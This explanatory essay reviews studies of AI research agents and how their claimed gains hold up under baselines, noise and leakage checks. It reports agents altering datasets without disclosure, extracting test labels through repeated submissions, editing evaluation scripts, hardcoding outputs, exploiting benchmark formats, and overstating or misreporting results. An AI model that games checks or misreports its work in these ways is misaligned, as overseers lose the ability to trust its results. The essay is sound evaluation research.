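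To detect peeking at the test data, Luo and colleagues flipped 20 or 30 percent of the test labels. A classifier that has learned the rule perfectly will disagree with every flipped label, so it should score at most about 80 or 70 percent. A much higher score means something is wrong. In 20 runs of each system, they found no sign that either had trained on the test data. But some scores exceeded the limit, and they found from the code that the systems had changed the data. The AI Scientist v2 used a smaller sample or made up its own dataset in five runs, and in three of these it reported an accuracy of 100 percent. Agent Laboratory did the same in two runs. Neither of Agent Laboratory's two papers mentioned the change, and some of The AI Scientist v2's papers also left it out.

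Checking scores against the limit detects leakage only when it pushes a score above the limit. Nine of Agent Laboratory's 20 runs scored below 60 percent, so a little leakage in those runs would have gone unnoticed.

To test how agents choose which measure to report, Luo and colleagues defined two versions of accuracy, one giving more weight to rows with many different shapes and the other to rows with many colors. They could make either score lower by flipping labels mainly in rows of one kind. Agent Laboratory's choice depended on the order of the two versions in the prompt rather than on which score made its results look better. When the shape-weighted version came first, it reported only that version in all 20 runs, including the ten in which that score was lower. The AI Scientist v2 reported both versions in 22 of 40 runs, but in 16 it reported neither and used a measure of its own choosing.

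The clearest fault was in how the systems chose which experiment to develop or report. Both use an internal scoring step that has access to test scores. Luo and colleagues took five experiments from each of 20 projects, with the same ranking on training, validation and test scores. They then reversed the order of the test scores, left everything else unchanged and had the systems choose again. The table shows how often each system chose each experiment, as a percentage of 200 trials.

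| Rank on training and validation | Agent Laboratory, original scores | Agent Laboratory, test scores reversed | The AI Scientist v2, original scores | The AI Scientist v2, test scores reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (best) | 78.5 | 43.5 | 82.0 | 31.5 |
| 2 | 8.0 | 20.5 | 8.0 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 9.5 | 11.0 | 7.5 | 3.5 |
| 4 | 3.0 | 15.0 | 2.5 | 15.0 |
| 5 (worst) | 1.0 | 10.0 | 0.0 | 49.0 |

When the test scores were reversed, The AI Scientist v2 chose the experiment with the worst validation score about half of the time. Nobody should look at test scores when choosing an experiment, although someone who sees a high validation score next to a low test score may reasonably suspect overfitting. Many metric-learning papers made the same mistake when they reported their best test accuracy. In the agent systems, the mistake comes from the design, and developers could correct it by hiding the test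 scores until the end.

### Nine agents and two researchers

In an Anthropic project, Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave agents an open research problem: how to train a strong model when the only labels come from a weaker one. This stands in for the problem of people supervising AI systems that are smarter than they are. The measure of success is the performance gap recovered:

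PGR = (s − w) / (c − w)

Here w is the weak model's accuracy, c is the strong model's accuracy after training on correct labels, and s is the strong model's accuracy after training with the method under test. If w is 60 percent, c is 80 percent and s is 75 percent, the method has recovered 0.75 of the gap between w and c.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods on a dataset of people's preferences between chat responses, and reached a score of 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem for five days (800 hours in total) and reached 0.97, at a cost of about $18,000.

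The agents put in far more effort than the researchers. Two people working eight hours a day for a week would put in 112 hours, about a seventh of the agents' time. The agents also started with the researchers' code for the earlier methods, and people had assigned each agent a different research direction. More importantly, the researchers were tuning old methods, while the agents were free to invent new ones. The figure of 0.23 is therefore a reasonable estimate of how well the old methods perform when tuned more than many baselines are. It doesn't show what two people could have invented in the same time, so it can't support the claim by Wen, Qiu and colleagues that the agents outperformed human researchers.

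Some of the agents' methods also used extra computation. One that reached 0.93 trained 16 models with different seeds and combined their predictions. Combining models often raises accuracy whatever the training method, so a fair comparison would do the same with the old methods.

The agents could also submit predictions to a scoring server as often as they liked, which Wen, Qiu and colleagues acknowledge turned their test set into a validation set. In an extreme case, an agent trained models with many seeds, kept the one with the best score and used it to train the next generation of models. Agents also extracted the correct answers for the five examples they were least sure about by changing one prediction at a time, resubmitting and checking whether the score rose. The researchers found that a cap on submissions prevented such tricks only when it was as strict as around ten submissions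 in hundreds of hours of work.

Lucky seeds and five stolen labels could explain some of the rise from 0.23 to 0.97, but probably not all of it. Tests on new data are better evidence. The researchers tested two of the agents' ideas on mathematics and coding datasets, allowing new hyperparameters but no changes to the method. The best idea worked on both. The other worked on mathematics but failed on code, apparently because it relies on the strong model's predictions before it is trained on the task, which are much worse for code.

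The team also tried one of the better ideas, which had scored 0.78 on the chat data, with Claude Sonnet 4 and Anthropic's production training system. The best configuration gained 0.5 points, which was within the noise. Wen, Qiu and colleagues suspect that they did not extract the model's preferences well enough. The trial provides no evidence that the idea works at scale, though a single trial can't show that it fails.

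The agents had not developed their methods on the mathematics and coding datasets because they kept finding ways to score well without solving the problem. In mathematics, they noticed that the most common answer to a question is often right. In coding, they worked out which solutions came from the same language model and which of these groups contained more correct ones. Neither trick needs the weak model's labels. High-scoring tricks of this kind also worked on harder test questions, so fresh data would not have exposed them. In mathematics, at least, a baseline that always picks the most common answer would have exposed the trick by matching the supposed advance's score.

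### Baselines taken from published work

Other researchers take their baselines from published papers, so that neither they nor the agent can choose a weak one to make the agent look good. In *ResearchGym*, Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026) took five award-winning papers from 2025 and removed the new method from each paper's code. They left the data, evaluation scripts and baselines, and asked an agent running GPT-5 to beat the strongest baseline. The agent tried each task three times and beat that baseline in one of the 15 runs, by 11.5 percent.

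Even that success was mixed. The task was to explain which parts of a time series had led a model to its prediction, and the score combined two measures of explanation quality. On one measure the agent scored 0.589 against the baseline's 0.448, a gain of 31 percent. On the other it scored 0.525 against 0.573, a loss of 8 percent. The reported 11.5 percent gain is the average of these two changes. Reporting only the first measure would have made the gain appear almost three times as large.

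On the other tasks, the agent's best runs were sometimes close to the baseline and sometimes far from it. On a test of learning new classes of images without forgetting old ones, the best run reached 80.4 percent, compared with 86.8 for the baseline. On a reinforcement-learning task, the best run earned 1,407 points, compared with 3,395 for the baseline. Garikaparthi and colleagues also tried giving the agent a short description of the winning idea from the original paper. On two tasks, the agent implemented the idea successfully but still fell short of the baseline. An agent that gets poor results from a good method would presumably also get poor results from a baseline it had to build itself.

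The logs contain some evidence of how agents handle comparisons when nobody makes them be careful. The agents often built on their own method without first checking that they could reproduce the baseline. They also changed several things at once, or altered the evaluation between experiments, so they could not tell whether they were making progress. One agent described its work as in a "strong state" when it was earning about 17 points on a task where the baseline earned 3,395.

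In another run, Claude Code used Opus 4.5 to match images with captions. One configuration found the right caption for 79.0 percent of images but the right image for only 0.1 percent of captions. Another found the right image for 79.26 percent of captions but the right caption for only 0.1 percent of images. The agent reported 79.0 and 79.26 as the results of a single method. Garikaparthi and colleagues rejected the result when they checked it. Both numbers were real, so a reader would have had to look at the separate runs to notice the problem.

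*ResearchGym* found its low success rate with models from 2025, which had one graphics processor and usually a budget of $10 to $20 per run. Later agents with more computing power have done much better against published baselines, though on different tasks.

*FML-bench* compares agents running a newer model, GPT-5.4, and gives them less freedom. Each agent gets 100 steps to improve a published baseline and sees only validation scores. The software then takes the version with the best validation score and tests it once. The result counts as

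improvement = max(0, (agent's score − baseline's score) / (best possible − worst possible))

For accuracy, an improvement of 0.10 means 10 percentage points. The top two agents averaged 0.193 and 0.192 over the 18 tasks.

Counting every loss as zero pushes this average up. If an agent's changes had no effect and the measured improvement varied around zero with standard deviation σ, the average would be σ/√(2π), or about 0.4σ, instead of zero. But if σ were 0.02, the average would be 0.008, so noise of that size can't explain 0.19. A bigger problem is that the agent gets 100 steps while the baseline stays as published, so the improvement may come from new ideas, tuning or both. Agents can still be compared with one another, which is the purpose of *FML-bench*, because they all start from the same code.

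### How much of the gain is tuning

To separate the effect of tuning from that of other changes, researchers have to give the baseline the same tuning budget as the agent. Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) did this for part of *Automating ML for Science*. They collected 20 scientific benchmarks, in fields from astronomy to ecology, and reproduced the best published model on each. Four agents then had 12 hours and eight GPUs to improve each model, without access to the test data. Claude Opus 4.6 improved on the baselines by an average of 10.4 percent, and Codex with GPT-5.4 by 4.4 percent.

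At least one of the four agents improved on each baseline, but this counts the best of four attempts. The best gains on three benchmarks were only 1.1 to 1.5 percent, so luck could explain them. On one of the three, ATAT, which involves classifying astronomical objects that change in brightness, four runs of Opus changed the score by between −0.3 and 0.9 percent. The version that Zhong and colleagues counted scored 83.47, which beat their reproduction of the baseline (82.79) but not the score in the original paper (83.50). Two benchmarks account for more than half of Opus's average gain, and its median gain was 5.6 percent.

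Zhong and colleagues reran Opus on six benchmarks with the same time and hardware, but let it tune only the hyperparameters, not change the loss or the network. This fills in the row missing from the leaf example, the old loss with tuned settings. The table compares these runs with the average of four unrestricted runs and shows whether the original paper had tuned the baseline.

| Benchmark | Baseline tuned in the original paper? | Gain, unrestricted agent (%) | Gain, tuning only (%) | Share from tuning |
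|---|---|---|---|---|
| DART-Eval (DNA activity) | no | 6.1 | 2.7 | 44% |
| TIDMAD (dark-matter signals) | no | 7.5 | 3.5 | 47% |
| CheMixHub (chemical mixtures) | yes | 11.6 | 1.4 | 12% |
| Mars-Bench (images of Mars) | yes | 45.9 | 4.3 | 9% |
| PFDelta (electricity grids) | yes | 47.9 | 4.6 | 10% |
| ATAT (astronomical objects) | yes | 0.5 | 0.2 | gain too small to divide |

Zhong and colleagues concluded that tuning the baseline recovers only a small part of the agent's gain on most benchmarks. But the share seems to depend on whether the original researchers had already tuned it. Tuning recovered nearly half of the gain on the two benchmarks where they had used fixed settings, and about a tenth on the three with sizable gains where they had tuned the baseline. Ten of the 20 baselines had fixed settings, and Zhong and colleagues tested tuning on only two of those. If the other eight are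 similar, tuning alone would account for a good part of the gains on half of the benchmarks.

Even so, untuned baselines don't explain the agents' success in general. Opus's median gain was 5.6 percent on the ten benchmarks with untuned baselines and 6.2 percent on the ten with tuned ones. The benchmarks use different measures, so these percentages are only roughly comparable, but if the agents' gains had come mainly from the lack of tuning, they should have been clearly larger where the baselines were untuned.

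The rest of the gain did not come mainly from new methods either. On Mars-Bench, Opus replaced one established object detector, RetinaNet, with another, Faster R-CNN, which raised the score for detecting cones from 16.5 to 30.4. Existing software thus beat the benchmark's best published result surprisingly easily. If an agent had instead proposed a new detector and compared it only with RetinaNet, it could have claimed a large gain while leaving out a simple alternative that also did well.

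On CarbonGlobe, a forest carbon forecasting task, Opus's 14.7 percent gain came from an ensemble of 14 models of the same type as the single baseline model. The ensemble took about 49 hours of processor time to train, compared with 4.5 for the baseline, so the two did not use equal training compute.

PFDelta is a benchmark for predicting how electricity flows through a grid. In its best-known run, Opus cut the error by 64.4 percent, partly by training the network on a version of the evaluation measure, an idea it found in only two of four runs. But Zhong and colleagues note that a standard numerical solver gives exact answers on the benchmark's small grids, and the benchmark doesn't measure running time. An agent could get a nearly perfect score by calling the solver. McGreivy and Hakim's checks for fluid solvers would also be useful here.

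For a three-day run, the researchers switched to a grid with 2,000 nodes, where the solver is slow, and penalized slow methods. Codex used a network to make a first guess and a few solver steps to improve it. This cut the error by 99.5 percent but took about 54 milliseconds per case, up to 20 times as long as the network alone, so part of the improvement came from extra running time.

The agents were poor judges of their own contributions. Claude Code repeatedly described a cosine learning-rate schedule, which has been standard for years, as a creative breakthrough. An agent that makes this mistake might well write a paper presenting ordinary tuning as a new method. Zhong and colleagues tried to make the agents more ambitious with written instructions on generating ideas, managing experiments and checking progress. These raised Opus's average gain from 10.4 to 20.1 percent. The instructions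 also ruled out tuning the baseline or running it with several seeds, so that the agent would spend its time on bolder ideas. This doesn't lower the score, because the baseline is fixed in advance, but the agent's own experiments then don't show how much of the gain tuning the baseline would have produced.

Agents don't always tune their own methods well, either. *Recovering Wasted Compute in Autoresearch Agents* (2026) reports that explicit advice on hyperparameter tuning improved the scores of AIDE, an agent that explores a tree of possible solutions, in seven of nine competitions. An agent that tunes neither its own method nor the baseline well may produce a comparison that looks balanced but shows neither method near its best.

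### Who controls the comparison

Before their main study, Zhong and colleagues ran a pilot in which agents worked with the original code and data from five benchmarks. The agents cheated seriously in five of 12 tasks. They scored only a favorable part of the test set, used test data to choose a model, changed the evaluation script, or wrote the final outputs directly into the code. In the main study, where a separate agent ran the final test on hidden data, auditing agents flagged no runs.

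The two sets of runs differed in more than the agents' access. Zhong and colleagues had also repaired the data splits and written missing training scripts, which left the agents fewer ambiguities to exploit. But the difference in results fits the other evidence. The systems that Luo and colleagues tested used test scores to choose experiments when those scores were visible, and Anthropic's agents picked seeds by test score when they could submit without limit.

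A hidden test set reveals when an agent has overfit the validation set, though it doesn't prevent the overfitting. In a three-day run on CarbonGlobe, Codex trained 80 to 100 models and blended their predictions in hundreds of small steps, each chosen to improve the validation score. The validation error fell by 37 percent, but the test error was 25 percent higher than the baseline's. An agent that reported its own validation score would therefore have claimed a large improvement. The exact gap between the validation and test results is uncertain, because Zhong and colleagues label the validation result as an ensemble's and the test result as a single model's.

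The table shows how these studies divided control of the comparison.

| Study | Baseline | Tuning of the baseline | Agent's access to test scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues | a score that the researchers made up | none, since no method was run | open, even when choosing what to report |
| Wen, Qiu and colleagues | four earlier methods | two people for seven days | unlimited scored submissions |
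| Garikaparthi and colleagues | strongest method supplied with each paper | left to the original papers | could run the scoring script at any time |
| *FML-bench* | published code | none beyond the original | none |
| Zhong and colleagues, main study | best published model, reproduced | done in 10 of 20 original papers | none |

A fixed outside baseline stops an agent from weakening the method it is compared against, and a hidden test set stops it from choosing results by test score, but the baseline may still be weak. An agent that starts from an untuned published model can follow every rule and still report a gain half of which comes from tuning. Anthropic's researchers addressed this by tuning the old methods themselves, but they let the agents see the test scores. A stricter design would combine a tuned baseline with a hidden test set and give the baseline and the agent the same computing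 budget. The tuning-only runs by Zhong and colleagues, on six benchmarks, come closest to this design.

There is much less evidence about agents that set their own baseline. The systems that Luo and colleagues tested could choose their data and measures, but the researchers supplied the score to beat. The agents in *ResearchGym* could have re-run the supplied baselines but often didn't, which suggests that they would not carefully tune a baseline they had to choose themselves. Researchers could test this by having an agent carry out a comparison instead of only planning one. They could then tune the baseline it chose and measure how much of the reported gain remains.

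## What happens when an agent can rerun cheaply

An agent with short training runs can try hundreds of changes, and each change it keeps becomes the baseline for the next. If it tests each change only once, a change that scored well by luck can enter the baseline and stay there. But short runs would let the agent repeat its comparisons far more often than most human researchers can.

### Karpathy's keep-if-better rule

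*autoresearch* (Karpathy, 2026) describes a system built from three files. The first, which stays fixed, prepares the data and contains the evaluation code. The second contains the model, optimizer and training loop, and the agent may change anything in it. The third contains instructions for the agent, which a person revises. Every experiment trains for exactly five minutes on one GPU, so the agent can run about 12 an hour or 100 overnight.

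The only score is validation bits per byte, the average number of bits the model needs to encode each byte of validation text, so lower is better. The fixed time makes it fair to compare a large, slow model with a small, fast one, but the winner is only the best model for five minutes of training on that GPU. Karpathy notes that people with different hardware can't compare their results.

The agent runs each change once and keeps it if the score beats the best so far. The table shows how this can go wrong, using invented scores with a standard deviation of 0.003 between repeated runs.

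| Run | Effect of the edit | True average | Measured score | Best score so far | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 1.000 | 1.001 | 1.001 | – |
| 1 | none | 1.000 | 0.996 | 0.996 | keep |
| 2 | improves by 0.002 | 0.998 | 0.999 | 0.996 | discard |
| 3 | worsens by 0.001 | 1.001 | 0.995 | 0.995 | keep |

The log shows an improvement of 0.006, but the final script is slightly worse than the one the agent started with. In run 1, a useless edit got a lucky score, which became the baseline. The agent then discarded a real improvement in run 2 because it didn't beat that baseline. In run 3, the agent kept a harmful edit because it also got a lucky score.

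The agent would have noticed the problem if it had rerun the script from run 1, since the second score would probably have been close to 1.000. Using the same seed throughout would not have removed the luck, because any change to a model also changes its random outcome, as Picard pointed out.

### From 12 layers to 24

Karpathy did check the agent's changes on a larger model. In March 2026, he took changes that a private version of autoresearch had found on a 12-layer model and applied them to a 24-layer one. The time needed to train a model that outscores GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, fell from 2.02 to 1.80 hours, the 11 percent gain that Kahn reported. The results are in nanochat's *Leaderboard*, which records how quickly people can train a model to beat GPT-2's score of 0.2565 on CORE, a combination of 22 tests.

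This result is unlikely to be luck. Karpathy had trained the previous record holder seven times with the same command, and its scores ranged from 0.2512 to 0.2677, with a standard deviation of about 0.005. Three of the seven runs scored below GPT-2. He trained the new version five times, and its average of 0.2690 was 0.012 higher than the old average. If both versions vary equally, that difference is nearly four standard errors. The new version also used about 8 percent less training data per parameter.

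These runs tested all 20 edits together, so some of them may do nothing. Settings that suit a small model also don't always suit a larger one. According to an earlier entry on the nanochat leaderboard, a batch size tuned for a 12-layer model was too small for a 26-layer one, and doubling it helped.

Karpathy expects the leading AI companies to have many agents tune small models and then to try the best ideas on progressively larger ones. According to Kahn, he called this "just engineering" but acknowledged that it is much more complex at scale, since his agent worked on only 630 lines of code. The leaderboard result supports one step of this plan, from 12 layers to 24. Gains can shrink as models grow further, as they did for the optimizers that Wen and colleagues tested.

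### Agents that rewrite prompts and scaffolds

The largest study of keep-if-better loops, *The Resolution Hypothesis* (Zeng, Lan and colleagues, 2026), examines agent evolution. In this approach, the model's weights stay fixed while a program rewrites its prompt, scaffold, skills (written advice for a type of task) or notes from earlier tasks, and keeps the versions that score higher. The study ran seven such methods 1,030 times in total, using six models and four main benchmarks.

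They distinguished two sources of variation. One is the evaluation noise σ, the standard deviation of the scores when the same finished prompt takes the same test repeatedly. The other is τ, the standard deviation in true quality between the prompts that separate runs of one method produce. If researchers run a method once and test the result m times, the variance of its average score is

τ² + σ²/m

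More testing reduces only the variation in scores that comes from testing. To reduce the variation between runs of the method, researchers have to run the whole method again. For a method run once and tested once, the typical standard deviation was between 1.7 and 4.1 points, depending on the benchmark.

In 171 published results from nine papers, the new method led its strongest competitor by a median of 3.4 points. None of the results came with an estimate of variance, and only six averaged more than one run of the method. Detecting a true lead of 3.4 points with 80 percent probability would take about 5 runs of each method on a benchmark of spreadsheet tasks and 23 on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks. With one run of each method, researchers would identify the best of four on Terminal-Bench 33 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent by guessing.

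The same noise affects the choices within a run. Zeng and colleagues collected 100 skills and applied a selection rule to one attempt with each. In comparisons between two skills, the rule picked the better one 49.7 percent of the time. Language models that judged the full record of an attempt did no better.

One attempt with each skill is weak evidence of which skill is better. Suppose an agent solves a task 50 percent of the time with one skill and 40 percent with another. Only the better skill succeeds in 30 percent of comparisons (0.5 × 0.6), only the worse one succeeds in 20 percent (0.4 × 0.5), and the remaining 50 percent are ties. If the rule breaks ties at random, it picks the better skill 55 percent of the time, even though the difference between the skills is large. Zeng and colleagues also had at most 14 other attempts per skill and task to determine which skill was better, so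 some of the apparent guessing may reflect uncertainty about the right answer.

They argue that finding good skills is not the problem, but part of their evidence for this is weak. In a separate set of 100 skills, the best one had a success rate of 57.5 percent, compared with an average of 49.2. Each rate came from 160 attempts, so its standard deviation could be as much as 4 points, and luck alone could put the best of 100 equally good skills up to 10 points above the average. Their own correction for luck gives a better estimate, which suggests that choosing the best skill for each task would add about 3.4 points. So useful skills exist, but their effects are small enough that a single attempt can miss them.

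To see how these errors add up, Zeng and colleagues retested every version from 16 evolution runs on Terminal-Bench, with eight attempts per task instead of one. The loops' own scores had risen by 6.9 to 9.0 points, but in the retests the change was between −3.2 and +0.4 points. The retests used the same tasks, so the loops' gains came almost entirely from lucky attempts.

Some published gains are too large for luck to explain. Zeng and colleagues picked the instruction from the evolved prompts that seemed most responsible for each gain, then added only that sentence to the original prompt. Across the 27 model-benchmark pairs with reported gains above 3 points, the added sentence recovered a median of 90 percent of the gain. Usually it specified the answer format that the scoring program accepted, or exploited a nonstandard version of the benchmark.

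They then repaired the scoring, for instance by grading an answer's meaning instead of its form, and the median gain fell from 17.6 to 0.8 points. This resembles the suspicion that training in some reinforcement-learning papers mainly taught the models to cope with the evaluation's format. An original prompt that specified the right format would have been a fairer baseline, and writing one requires no search. The loops did find the sentence that specifies the format, though, which is useful to someone whose software accepts only that format.

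These figures should not be applied to autoresearch, because Terminal-Bench records only success or failure, while validation loss changes smoothly and varies less between runs. The result about choosing between skills comes from this one benchmark. Zeng and colleagues mention that loops that evolve programs with repeatable scores, such as GPU code, have improved steadily, but leave open whether noise limits those loops too.

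### A winning program and the idea behind it

Rerunning a paper's code tests that code, but the paper's claim is usually about the idea behind it. If another programmer implemented the leaf researchers' new loss from its description, the details and the score might both differ. *The Implementation Lottery* (Ning, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) measured how much such differences between implementations matter.

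Ning and colleagues wrote descriptions of ideas for changing a gradient-boosting model, which builds many small decision trees one after another. One idea was whitening, which transforms the input columns so that they are no longer correlated. Coding agents then wrote several programs from each description. The main comparison covered 18 classification tasks with four ideas each. Five programs per idea competed on one part of the data. The researchers used twelve new programs per idea to measure how well the idea worked on average, and they tested both groups of programs on another part of the data.

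The four primary tests checked whether the rule for choosing an idea affects how good the chosen idea is. Two compared the best of three programs with the average of three, and two compared a single program with the average of five. None found a difference (p ≥ 0.56 after correction for multiple tests). But the two rules tied on 8 to 11 of the 18 tasks, so the tests could easily have missed a modest difference.

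In a preplanned secondary test, the researchers chose the idea with the best average over five programs. They then compared its highest-scoring program with the twelve new programs for the same idea. The table shows accuracy gains over the unchanged model, in points.

| Agent | Gain of the selected program | Average gain of new programs | Difference (95% interval) | Median difference per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
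| Limited to four model calls | 0.48 | 0.10 | 0.38 (0.08 to 0.82) | 0.03 |
| Free coding session | 0.80 | 0.35 | 0.45 (0.05 to 1.12) | 0.02 |

Someone who reused the selected program could expect the first gain, while someone who reimplemented the idea would get, on average, a fifth to less than half of that gain. The selected program's advantage carried over to new data, so luck on the test set doesn't fully explain it. The low medians show that most of the advantage came from a few tasks.

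Crashes may account for part of the difference. Ning and colleagues counted a failed program as a 10 percent loss of accuracy, so one crash among twelve new programs could lower their average by up to 0.8 points. When they included only complete programs that a language model judged faithful to the description, one task accounted for 97 percent of the total difference for the free-session agents. Without that task, the average difference for these agents fell from 0.33 to 0.01 points. For the limited agents, the task with the largest difference accounted for 74 percent of the total. There is some evidence that a winning program outperforms new programs written from the same idea, but not that this usually happens.

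Across all the experiments, 69 to 83 percent of the complete programs had the same accuracy on all three seeds, while the standard deviation between programs for the same idea was about one point. Rerunning one of these programs with new seeds would make its result look very reliable without showing whether the idea works when someone else implements it. This pattern may be peculiar to the setup, since gradient boosting doesn't start from random weights as a neural network does. Some test sets were also small. In one with 160 items, the best and worst of twelve programs differed by only two items.

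Ning and colleagues also worked out how to divide a budget between new programs and new seeds. With J programs and K seeds for each, the variance of an idea's average score is

σ_M²/J + σ_R²/(JK)

where σ_M² is the variance between programs and σ_R² the variance between seeds. Suppose σ_M² is 6 and σ_R² is 1, and writing a program costs as much as three training runs. A budget of 40 training runs then pays for ten programs with one seed each, or eight programs with two seeds each. The variance is 0.70 in the first case and 0.81 in the second, so it is better to write more programs. For the variances that Ning and colleagues measured, a second seed is worthwhile only when writing a program costs at least 9.5 or 13 times as much as a training run, depending on the type of agent.

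### Checks before and after the search

An agent can avoid some false improvements by rerunning a change before keeping it. *AutoScientists* (Gao, Fang and Zitnik, 2026) describes a team of agents that share a log of experiments and a current best model. The team first measures how much scores vary. If an apparent improvement falls within that variation, an agent has to confirm it with a second seed before the changed model can replace the current best.

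Requiring a change to beat the current model twice instead of once is only a modest filter. If changes are compared with the current model's known true average, this requirement lowers the chance of keeping a useless change from 50 to 25 percent, and the chance of keeping a real gain of one standard deviation from 84 to 71 percent. If they are compared with a best score that was lucky, useful and useless changes are both less likely to pass. Rerunning the current model as well would correct this.

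Gao and colleagues compared their system with autoresearch on the same language-model training task. Their system reached an intermediate score in 34 experiments, while autoresearch needed 65. Starting from a model it had already improved, their system made seven more accepted improvements, while autoresearch made none in 100 experiments. The comparison doesn't show how much the second seed helped, because the two systems also organize their agents differently.

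It is surprising that the keep-if-better loop accepted none of its 100 changes. If most of them had been harmless, some should have appeared to improve the score by luck. Most of the changes probably made training worse, or the starting score was itself lucky and therefore hard to beat. Either way, the number of changes a loop accepts is a poor measure of how many real improvements it has found.

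*Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy* (Jain and Linares, 2026) puts the check at the end instead. Its agent tunes the training of a network that steers a spacecraft, for example to dock with another craft without entering a forbidden zone. During the search, the agent judges each configuration by a single run. Before each run, it must write down its hypothesis and a numerical result that would count as failure.

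When the search ends, a separate procedure measures the noise between seeds and retrains the best configuration on new seeds. The result counts only if it beats the baseline by a fixed margin relative to that noise. The procedure then removes the agent's edits one at a time to see which matter. The search may still waste time building on lucky scores, but the final claim doesn't use those scores. But if an agent submitted many configurations and reported only the best retest, selection bias would return.

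On both spacecraft problems that Jain and Linares tried, the agent's configuration beat the baseline by many standard deviations. But rerunning with fresh seeds could not show whether the baseline was weak. The agent could change only the values of existing hyperparameters, so its entire gain came from tuning, while the baseline's configuration stayed fixed. Jain and Linares therefore also ran a random search over the same settings, with the same budget per run. It did worse than the agent on both problems and found no acceptable solution for docking. This result is better evidence that the agent's choices were useful than its lead over the fixed baseline.

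### What proper replication costs

If a run takes only five minutes, an agent can check its edits much more strictly. Suppose it tries 100 edits, of which 10 improve the score by one standard deviation and 90 do nothing. It compares every edit with the starting script, whose average score it already knows. The table gives the expected results of three rules.

| Rule for keeping an edit | Useful edits kept | Useless edits kept | Runs | Time |
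|---|---|---|---|---|
| One run beats the starting average | 8.4 | 45.0 | 100 | 8 hours |
| Two runs both beat it | 7.1 | 22.5 | 153 | 13 hours |
| One run beats it, then the average of eight new runs beats it by 0.58 standard deviations | 7.4 | 2.3 | 527 | 44 hours |

The share of the agent's kept edits that are useful rises from 16 percent under the first rule to 77 percent under the last. The whole procedure under the last rule needs fewer runs than the 700 that Karpathy's agent made in two days. With the 24-layer model, which takes 1.8 hours per run on eight GPUs, it would take about 40 days. Small models are therefore best for thorough replication, although the results still need checking on larger ones.

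A final check of all the edits together takes even less time. Training the first and last scripts 16 times each takes 32 runs, or less than three hours. Testing 20 kept edits separately, by removing each in turn and training the resulting script 16 times, would take another 320 runs, or about 27 hours.

Some agents already replicate their results without detailed instructions. In Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, 18 models made 153 runs at a contest to train a small language model to a validation loss of 3.28 in as few steps as possible. To claim a record, an agent had to train its version on eight fixed seeds and reach an average loss of 3.27859. With that margin, a version that only just reaches 3.28 has about a one-in-a-thousand chance of passing by luck. Prime Intellect had tightened the rules after some agents in earlier experiments manipulated the number of samples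 to pass the statistical test.

The instructions slightly overestimated the noise. In 62 of about 100 runs, the agent measured the noise itself instead of trusting the estimate, and these runs were concentrated near the top of the results. In 42 runs, the agent also found that scores vary much less when the seed stays the same, so comparing two versions on a shared seed let it detect smaller differences with the same amount of compute.

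The stronger models usually tested borderline changes on three seeds and ran all eight only when the extra runs seemed worthwhile. After combining several changes, they removed each in turn and dropped any that no longer helped. Kimi K3, for example, deleted two components of its previous record after a new normalization step made them unnecessary. The stronger models also retried ideas that had failed with an earlier version. The best run, by Claude Fable 5, reached the target in 2,726 steps, compared with 3,290 for the tuned starting version and 2,600 for the latest human record claim. None of the runs produced a fundamentally new method.

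It isn't clear that careful replication caused the better results, since a stronger model may also have better ideas and write better code. But Prime Intellect reports that almost all the models found the same winning ideas and differed mainly in how they ran and interpreted experiments, which suggests that replication is part of the explanation. The models' exact ranking is less certain, because Prime Intellect started most models at least three times and continued the best attempt after 24 hours, which introduced some selection bias into the final scores.

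The record rule also has a weakness, because every claim uses the same eight seeds. An agent that made 50 independent claims, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance of passing by luck, would have about a 5 percent chance of at least one false record. A final test on eight new seeds would catch most false records.

Weaker models often rejected an idea after one seed or treated their own programming errors as evidence against it. More seeds would have helped with the first mistake but not the second. Grok 4.5 twice dropped a useful normalization step because of bugs in its scaling code. Rerunning that code would have repeated the bugs, but a fresh implementation might have shown that the step worked.

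## Turning a reality-check study into an automated audit

Replication helps rule out luck, but a gain over a weak baseline can also replicate. Someone other than the agent has to tune the baseline and repeat the comparison, as Musgrave and colleagues did for fourteen methods in metric learning. An automated audit would apply much the same procedure to a single claim by a research agent, with software carrying out most of the steps.

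### The steps of an audit

The auditor would be a program that runs fixed checks and uses a language model to read the agent's report and write any missing code. The table lists its steps in order.

| Step | What logs can settle | What needs new compute | What needs judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| State the claim as a comparison | which scores and settings the agent reported | nothing | which comparison the agent's words imply |
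| Hold the data, network and metric constant | whether both methods used the same ones | new runs if they did not | whether this setup handicaps either method |
| Count the tuning trials | how many each method received | nothing | which runs count as tuning |
| Retune the baseline | what budget the new method had | the same budget for the baseline | which range of settings to search |
| Add a simple method | whether the agent tried one | tuning and final runs | which method a competent researcher would try |
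| Rerun both methods on fresh seeds | how much any earlier repeats varied | about ten runs of each | how small a gain would matter |
| Open an unused test set once | whether the agent had access to it | scoring only | whether the data suit the claim |
| Remove components | what the agent changed | several runs per reduced version | what counts as one component |
| Give a verdict with an interval | nothing further | nothing further | how far the result applies |

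The checks that need only logs take little time, but outsiders often don't have the logs. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) examined 24 automated research systems. Developers had released code for 83 percent of them, but seeds or execution traces for only 38 percent. Without a trace, an outsider can't count an agent's tuning trials. A company that audits its own agents can avoid this problem by saving the logs from every run.

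Auditors also need to check that the logs support the report. *RECLAIM* (2026) tests whether agents can reproduce machine-learning papers. Its auditing agent reads only the files from the run and traces each number to the command that produced it. If the agent finds no evidence for a number, the claim fails. *Beyond the Text* (2026) adds a dynamic check, in which agents rerun experiments in isolated environments. But a number can pass both checks and still come from an untuned baseline.

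Software can already do part of the work of adding simple baselines to a study. The workflow in *Automatic Construction of Strong Simple Baselines* built them for 36 studies from major journals, using each paper's dataset, prediction target and metric.

Holding the setup constant can hide a real gain, as small batches did for the FastAP loss in metric learning. *Verify Claims, Not Scores* (Alzahrani, 2026) measured a similar effect in a simulated market with hidden good and bad periods. When an ideal investor could only switch between two preset portfolios, knowing whether the current period was good or bad raised the Sharpe ratio (average return divided by volatility) by 0.07 ± 0.08. When the investor could hold a different portfolio in each period, the gain was 0.28 ± 0.08. The investor had the same information both times but little chance to use it in the first test.

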